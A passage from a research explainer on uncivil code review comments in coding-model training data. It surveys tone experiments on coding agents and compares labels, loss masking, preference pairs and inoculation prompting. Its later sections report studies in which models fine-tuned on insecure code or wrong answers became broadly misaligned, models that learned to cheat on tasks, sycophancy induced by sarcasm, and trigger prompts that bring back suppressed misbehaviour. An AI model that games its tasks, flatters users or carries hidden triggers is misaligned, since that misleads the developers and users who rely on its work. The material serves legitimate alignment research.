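The 10% share that worked best is about eight times the share of uncivil comments in CodeReviewer. Even the smallest share tested, 5%, is four times CodeReviewer's share, and it gave less than half the benefit in preference training. In StarCoder 2's pretraining data, uncivil review comments account for fewer than 3 tokens in 10,000, so the 4chan share was more than 300 times as high.

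General web text also contains plenty of rudeness, so deleting a few thousand review comments wouldn't stop a model trained on it from learning about insults. The model might learn less about reviewers' particular kinds of rudeness, such as the sarcasm in "Nice, an average that works until somebody uses it", but developers are sarcastic in many other places too.

The type of toxicity also differs. The 4chan posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, so they closely matched one of the tests, ToxiGen, which consists of statements about minority groups. Learning to recognise contempt for a programmer's competence may need different examples and a different amount of them. It is also unclear how the result would change in a larger model, which has more dimensions but represents more concepts.

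The biggest difference is the order of training. Li and colleagues added toxic text at the start and suppressed the model's toxicity later. The comment generators in most code review studies finish their training on review comments, so no later stage removes what they learn. Toxic text at that point makes a model more toxic, as Gehman and colleagues showed by training GPT-2 further on such text.

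A fairly cheap experiment could test this argument on code review. Researchers could fine-tune two comment generators, one with the uncivil comments and one without, and then give both the same preference training for civility. If the argument holds, the first generator should write fewer uncivil comments than the second and report at least as many bugs.

### Rude feedback as input

Coding agents often have to deal with criticism. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. *SWE-chat* does not measure how much of this pushback was uncivil.

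Some uncivil review comments were probably written to colleagues. A survey by Rahman et al., cited in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, found that 56% of 171 developers had encountered uncivil discourse at work, most of them at least once a month.

Developers' replies to review agents give a better idea of what agents receive. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers usually ignore a review comment they don't want to act on. Of 15,652 unresolved comments by agents, only 1,056 received a reply. In the 470 discussions the researchers read, developers most often accepted the suggestion without marking it as resolved (114) or explained that the code was intentional (112). They dismissed the comment as useless in only 11 discussions (2.3%), often with a negative or sarcastic reply such as "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk". Because the researchers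 sorted replies by reason and not by tone, the other categories may also include rude replies.

Disagreement is much more common than rudeness. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, another review agent, and discussed or rejected the rest.

Even the reply about being drunk is useful, because an agent can learn from "No it isn't" that its claim is wrong. The agent should recheck the claim and ignore the joke. It also shouldn't treat a negative tone as a rejection. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, Cursor received the largest share of negative comments, yet projects merged 65% of its pull requests, the second-highest rate among five agents. The researchers note that negative comments often concern presentation and don't reject the code.

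Several experiments have tested whether tone affects how well models write code:

- Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026), in *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, gave three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, prompts in five tones. Neutral prompts had the highest average score for correctness, at 5.88 out of 10. Sarcasm lowered the score by 9.0%, politeness by 4.7% and threats by 1.5%. Sarcasm also made the models 82.5% more sycophantic.
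- Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, turned eight ways of influencing colleagues into prompt templates and collected about 180,000 responses from five open-weight models. Prompts that applied pressure, especially by stressing urgency, tended to produce less correct and less secure code.
- Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, rewrote formal bug reports and feature requests in the casual style that people use with agents, while keeping all the information. None of the four models they tested did significantly better or worse. Leaving out the desired behaviour from a bug report, however, lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points.

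The sarcasm results are the most relevant to review comments. Read literally, "Nice, an average that works until somebody uses it" is partly praise, so a sycophantic model might thank the reviewer and leave the bug unfixed. But politeness also lowered correctness, and by more than threats did, so the results don't show that incivility is especially harmful.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that an agent may also do badly with rude feedback because it lacks information, though they tested casual language, not rudeness. A reviewer who writes only "Did you even run this?" hasn't told the agent what the code should do. Ben Sghaier and colleagues' labelling model gave uncivil comments lower scores for relevance, so many may lack such details. Training an agent on rude comments can't supply information that the reviewer left out.

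An experiment on tone has to keep the instructions the same, which is hard to do. *Under Pressure* (2026) tests small models on programming tasks, with follow-up messages in eight emotional styles. The calm message asks for "the most truthful, general, constraint-aware answer", while the pressure message says that a narrow shortcut is acceptable. A model that takes the shortcut may therefore be following the instructions rather than reacting to the tone.

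Outside coding, the evidence on rude prompts is mixed and the effects are mostly small. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same model on 570 questions and found almost no difference, with 89.0% for rude prompts and 88.5% for very polite ones. A different 2026 paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, reports that the direction of the effect varies between models.

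None of these experiments changed the training data, so they can't show whether keeping uncivil comments would help. If about 1.23% of CodeReviewer's 150,000 training examples for code refinement are uncivil, roughly 1,850 uncivil comments are paired with the developer's revised code. These pairs could teach a model to find the request in an insulting comment. To test this, researchers could train one refinement model with these examples and another with the same number of civil ones instead, then compare the two on uncivil comments and on versions of those comments with only the insults removed.

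Developers could also generate rude feedback instead of keeping real examples. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who get angry, at three levels from mild to extreme, when an agent fails or takes too long. Developers can generate as many examples as they want this way, without reproducing attacks on real people. But a model told to sound angry may not produce the dry sarcasm or private jokes of real reviewers, and its comments don't come with a developer's actual fix. Real comments would be especially useful for testing whether training on simulated anger works.

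### Moderation needs real examples

Uncivil comments are also needed outside the training of coding models, to build and test tools that detect toxicity. In a 2024 GitHub survey cited by Imran and colleagues, 64% of developers had experienced or witnessed negative interactions, and 21% said such interactions had led them to stop contributing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes an agent that monitors review comments and steps in when one is toxic. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data makes a model worse at recognising it.

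Imran and colleagues show how moderators could use complete discussions. They collected 159 GitHub threads that had turned toxic and 207 that hadn't. In the toxic threads, the first toxic comment typically came three comments after the discussion had started to go wrong, and in 64% of the threads it came within 24 hours. The earlier comments more often contained words such as "you" and "why", or expressed frustration.

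The researchers showed a language model each discussion, leaving out the first toxic comment and everything after it. The model summarised how the discussion was developing and then estimated the risk of toxicity. The best F1 score was 0.90 on the researchers' own threads and 0.80 on 308 threads from an older dataset. Such predictions would give moderators some time to intervene, though 34 of the 198 toxic threads the researchers examined became toxic without warning.

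Making every comment polite would erase many of these signals. Deleting only the toxic comments would keep the early warnings but remove the evidence of how the discussion ended. Researchers studying moderation therefore need the original threads, in order. CodeReviewer is poorly suited to this because its comment generation set keeps only the earliest comment on each piece of code. Researchers can keep a separate archive for moderation and still clean the data they use to train a comment generator.

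### The cost of keeping them as targets

In comment generation, the loss rewards a model for reproducing uncivil comments just as it does for any others, and without labels the model has no signal to avoid them. A model that simply imitated CodeReviewer would write about 12 uncivil comments in every 1,000.

Later preference training could reduce that rate, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this training might work better because of the uncivil examples. But a developer who skips it gets the drawback of keeping those examples without the benefit. Using the same comments only as input for code refinement is much safer.

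## Can a model learn from uncivil comments without imitating them?

It probably can, at least in part. Four training methods let a model learn from text that its developers don't want it to imitate. Each has reduced toxic output in at least one experiment, though none of those experiments used code review comments. Research on uncivil review comments has mostly dealt with detecting them. According to the literature review *Automating Code Review* (2025), one model, by Rahman and colleagues, rephrases them. The only options Ben Sghaier and colleagues recommend are cleaning up such comments or leaving them out.

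Take the invented comment on the `average` function again: "Did you even run this? Anyone with a week of Python knows it crashes on an empty list. Check the length before dividing." The bug report is correct and the insults are useless. Each method treats the comment differently:

| Method | How training uses the comment | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The model learns to write it after an "uncivil" tag | A reliable detector |
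| Loss masking | The model reads the insults but learns to write only the rest | A detector that finds the exact words |
| Preference pairs | The model learns to favour a polite rewrite over it | A rewrite with the same technical content |
| Inoculation prompting | The model learns to write it after an instruction to be rude | An instruction that already makes the model rude |

### Labels

With labels, also called conditional training, a tag c comes before each comment y on a code change x, and the model minimises

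L = − log P(y | x, c)

The tag is "civil" or "uncivil". When the model is in use, the developers always supply "civil".

If a model imitated its training data perfectly, labeling comments as civil or uncivil would work no better than deleting the uncivil ones. Asked for a civil comment, the model would copy only the civil ones in both cases. Suppose 100 reviewers look at a careless mistake. Sixty report it, 20 of them rudely, and the other 40 comment politely on something else. Only 40 of the 80 civil comments mention the mistake, so the model would report it 50% of the time instead of 60%. Labels can beat deletion only because real models share knowledge between the two labels. For example, what a model learns from a rude comment about empty lists may help it write a civil one.

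Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labels on small models with 124 million parameters. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence, based on its score from the Detoxify classifier, and found that this worked much better than one marker per document. In the invented comment, "Check the length before dividing" would be marked good, but the diagnosis would be marked bad because it shares a sentence with an insult.

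After ordinary pretraining, the model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. After pretraining with labels, the score was 0.0011, and the model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Models trained with the other methods, including filtering, did worse on that test. Detoxify both labelled the training text and graded the output, so the scores leave out any toxicity it can't detect.

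Labels did less well on code. Korbak and colleagues also tagged each line of a Python dataset by whether it followed PEP 8, the language's style guide. Filtering produced better style than labels did, and it was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining on a test that allowed 100 attempts at each programming problem.

Models that saw the labels throughout pretraining ended up less toxic than models that saw them only in the last half or last tenth of training. A team that fine-tunes an existing model on labelled review comments also adds the labels late, so it should expect a smaller benefit.

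Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used Perspective API to label blocks of about 2,000 tokens. One method, MEDA, adds a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1". The other, INST, adds a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on RealToxicityPrompts. INST reduced toxicity probability by 61% on average when the non-toxic sentence came before each prompt, but most of that reduction disappeared when the researchers left the sentence out. Replacing toxic blocks with non-toxic ones reduced toxicity probability by 17%. INST models also got slightly better at recognising offensive text, whereas filtering usually makes models worse at it.

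A later comparison was less favourable. Li and colleagues, who ran the 4chan experiment, used both methods as alternatives to their own:

| Training | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| MEDA | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| INST | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |

Toxicity roughly halved on statements about minority groups but barely changed on RealToxicityPrompts, where Prabhumoye and colleagues had found a large effect. The two teams used different models, training text and measures, which makes it hard to tell why their results differ. In code review, a "civil" tag might likewise work on one kind of rudeness and not on another.

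A model can also learn to predict the tag instead of reading it. Sam and colleagues scattered a warning tag through harmful pretraining examples. As the trained model generated text, a search procedure compared several continuations and dropped those after which the model predicted the tag was likely. This worked best when the tags were present from the start of pretraining. A review model trained this way could draft several comments and discard those after which it predicts the tag is likely, without a separate incivility detector.

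Mistakes in the labels carry over to the output. If 2.5% of comments are uncivil and the detector misses half of them, the missed ones are tagged "civil", and a model that imitates its training data would write about 13 uncivil comments in every 1,000 even when prompted with that tag. The model also still learns to be rude on request. When Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that provoke toxic replies, the model trained with labels resisted much better than the ordinary one, but its replies kept getting more toxic through all ten rounds.

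### Loss masking

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object to labels for this reason: the model first learns to write toxic text and then has to suppress it, so an attacker may be able to bring it out. They change the loss instead:

L = − Σₜ [ mₜ · log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + (1 − mₜ) · fₜ ]

As before, mₜ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write. For toxic tokens, mₜ is 0 and a different term, fₜ, applies. In plain masking, fₜ is 0, so these tokens add nothing to the loss. In the "unlikelihood" version, fₜ is log(1 − P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)), which penalises the model for giving the token a high probability. In both versions, the model still uses the toxic tokens to predict what comes next.

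In the invented comment, the mask would cover only the insults, as Rathi and Radford's token filter would. A model trained this way to generate comments learns to write "it crashes on an empty list" after an insult, but when it reviews code there is no insult to continue from, so some of what it learned may not carry over. Masking the whole comment would have the same result as deleting the example, because nothing would be left to predict.

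Masking works better on whole pull requests. If the author replies "Fixed, it now returns None for an empty list", the developers can mask the entire rude comment and train the model on the reply. To predict "empty list", the model has to use the reviewer's comment.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered its pretraining data for toxicity. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, mixing in about 212 million tokens of Reddit text from documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence. The plain mask covered about 115 million tokens, or 3% of the data, a share much closer to the level of incivility in review data than that in the 4chan experiment.

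The model trained normally on all the Reddit text wrote clearly more toxic text than the others. Both masked models avoided most of that increase. They were also better than the normally trained model at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, as measured by a simple classifier on their internal activity. Training on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences brought no such improvement, so the toxic sentences seem to have helped. The pattern held after the researchers fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions.

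False alarms do more harm in unlikelihood training than in plain masking. When the detector flags a harmless word, masking loses only a little training text, whereas unlikelihood training teaches the model to avoid that word. Wang and colleagues found that unlikelihood training slightly harmed their model when they applied it to sentences that were only possibly toxic, so they restricted it to the clearest cases. Even then, the model predicted ordinary Reddit text less well than one trained with plain masking (perplexity 17.9 versus 17.1; lower is better). A review model trained this way with a general-purpose detector might learn to avoid harmless phrases such as "kill the process".

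An insult that the detector misses gets the normal loss, and the model learns to write it. Even masked insults can do harm, because the model still reads them as context. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) studies wrong words in training text and reports that one kind does more damage when the model reads it than when the model learns to predict it. Instead of masking, the paper proposes keeping the loss and marking the wrong word, so that later predictions can take its unreliability into account. Keeping the loss on insults would teach the model to write them, but a developer could mark the insults and also mask their loss.

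### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two comments on the same code change, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred comment y⁺ could be "This crashes on an empty list. Check the length before dividing", and the rejected comment y⁻ would be the original. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on such pairs with this loss:

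L = − log σ( β · [ log (P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

P is the probability from the model in training, and P₀ is the probability from a copy of the model frozen before this training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the polite comment has become, and the second does the same for the rude one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to that difference.

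At the start, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the polite comment and halves that of the rude one, the difference between the logarithms is log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

The formula doesn't encode politeness as the reason for the preference, so the model can lower the loss by learning any difference that is consistent across the pairs. In a close rewrite like this one, both comments contain the diagnosis and the fix, so their effects largely cancel out and most of the remaining difference comes from the insults. If the rewrites mostly begin with "consider", as CuREV's do, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to start its comments with that word.

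Changes to the technical content do more damage. Suppose the rewriting model produces "This returns 0 for an empty list, so consider checking the length." The comment is polite but false, because the function crashes on an empty list. DPO would raise the probability of the false claim and lower that of the true one. In CuREV's rewrite of the comment about ids, a question became a recommendation with an invented reason. Training on that preference pair would teach a model to favour unfounded advice over a question. Fine-tuning on the rewrite alone would also teach the bad advice, but it wouldn't train the model against the original.

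The loss also depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two comments. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both comments less likely, as long as the rude one's likelihood drops faster. The model may then become less likely to write the correct diagnosis in any form.

Training on false rewrites might even affect a model's behavior outside code review. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems, with no harmful content. After training on mildly wrong answers, 4% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. Misalignment rose with how strongly the model disbelieved what it was trained to write. In a second experiment, which used false facts about current events, a safety classifier flagged at most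 2.2% of any dataset. These were ordinary fine-tuning runs on datasets containing only wrong answers. A few bad rewrites among thousands of good ones are a much smaller risk, but a toxicity check wouldn't find them.

No one appears to have published a test of preference training on pairs of polite and rude code review comments. The nearest work in software may be *DPO-F+* (2025), which uses preference training to bring feedback on code repairs closer to what developers want. Li and colleagues' preference training worked well on the model whose training data included 4chan posts, but the preference pairs covered general helpfulness, not tone.

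ToxiShield's roughly 10,000 toxic comments and GPT-4o's rewrites of them could serve as pairs for a test, once someone removes the pairs whose technical content differs. Adding some pairs in which a blunt but correct comment ranks above a polite but wrong one would help teach the model that accuracy matters more than tone.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the uncivil comment as it is and changes the prompt. During training, developers put an instruction such as "Write a sneering review of this change" before the code, and they leave it out afterwards. The idea is that if the instruction already makes the model sneer, training on the comment will do little to make it more sneering in general.

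Two teams developed the method separately in 2025 and published it under the same title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the simplest demonstration. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each training example. The fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, but often in the capital letters it had learned from the data.

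Another experiment used data in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half had the instruction, the model learned to answer in French. Review data would be a similar mixture of civil and uncivil comments, with the instruction only before the uncivil ones. In three experiments on emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code, so an instruction for review comments should name rudeness specifically.

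The experiment closest to code review is in *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue against their opinions. They picked replies that were both persuasive and toxic, which resemble review comments that are rude but right. Training with four of the five instructions they tried made the model less abusive than training without one and telling the model to be respectful when in use. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than milder wording, and an instruction to trigger a moderation system did not work. The successful instructions also made the replies slightly more persuasive, although the language model that judged them may have scored polite replies higher.

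Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a rough formula:

rudeness after = rudeness before + k · (rudeness of the training text − rudeness the instruction already causes)

Here k measures how much of a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it, and in their tests it was close to 1. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, a model normally scores 2 and the training comments score 40. Training without an instruction brings the model to 40, while training with an instruction that already raises its score to 35 leaves it at 2 + (40 − 35) = 7 once the instruction is removed. Developers can therefore compare instructions before training by checking which makes the untrained model behave most like the data.

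The same formula applies to traits that the developers want to keep. In one test, a model was trained on empathetic, playful text with an instruction to be playful. It learned neither trait, because the instruction had also made it more empathetic. Similarly, telling a model to be harsh probably makes it point out more faults, so training with that instruction could stop it from learning to point them out later. "Sneer at the author" is a safer instruction than "be harsh" because it is less likely to affect how many faults the model points out.

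The method is also sensitive to wording and to the length of training. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" removed much of the benefit. Longer training seemed to weaken the protection, perhaps because the model gradually forgot what the instruction meant. That could be a serious problem if someone put "be rude" in front of every comment in CodeReviewer to avoid using a detector. Almost 99% of the comments are civil, so the model would soon learn that "be rude" means "write a normal review."

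Unwanted behaviour can also return after inoculation, in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model seemed much better aligned when it had no system prompt. But misaligned answers came back under harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", and were especially common when the prompt encouraged the model to offend people. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

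In another experiment, they inoculated models against training examples that hinted at the identity of Adolf Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when given the training instruction, compared with 31% for models that had not been inoculated. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the claim back in some models. Inoculating with a differently worded instruction left a much narrower trigger. If tone behaves the same way, telling a review model "Never sneer at the author" could bring back the sneering that a team had trained away.

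Training on text the model wrote itself, or on text with written-out reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it. In an experiment with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 21.6% of the time after training on another model's text and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written-out reasoning to the training text lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Human review comments have neither advantage, because the model didn't write them and they rarely include the reviewer's reasoning. These differences may help explain why the method works better at Anthropic, which has begun using it to train Claude. The company's researchers reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in models that had learned to cheat on tasks.

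Using an invented word that never occurs in ordinary prompts can avoid accidental triggers. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string doesn't work as an inoculation, so the model has to learn what the word means first. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on documents describing AIs that misbehave only in the context the token names, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. It still picked up harmless habits from the data, such as answering in German.

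The results did not hold up reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Even without the token, prompts similar to the training prompts still brought back some misalignment, and an ordinary inoculation instruction reduced risky advice more than the token did. For a small set of uncivil review comments, it is therefore better to try an ordinary instruction first and to include prompts about tone in the tests.
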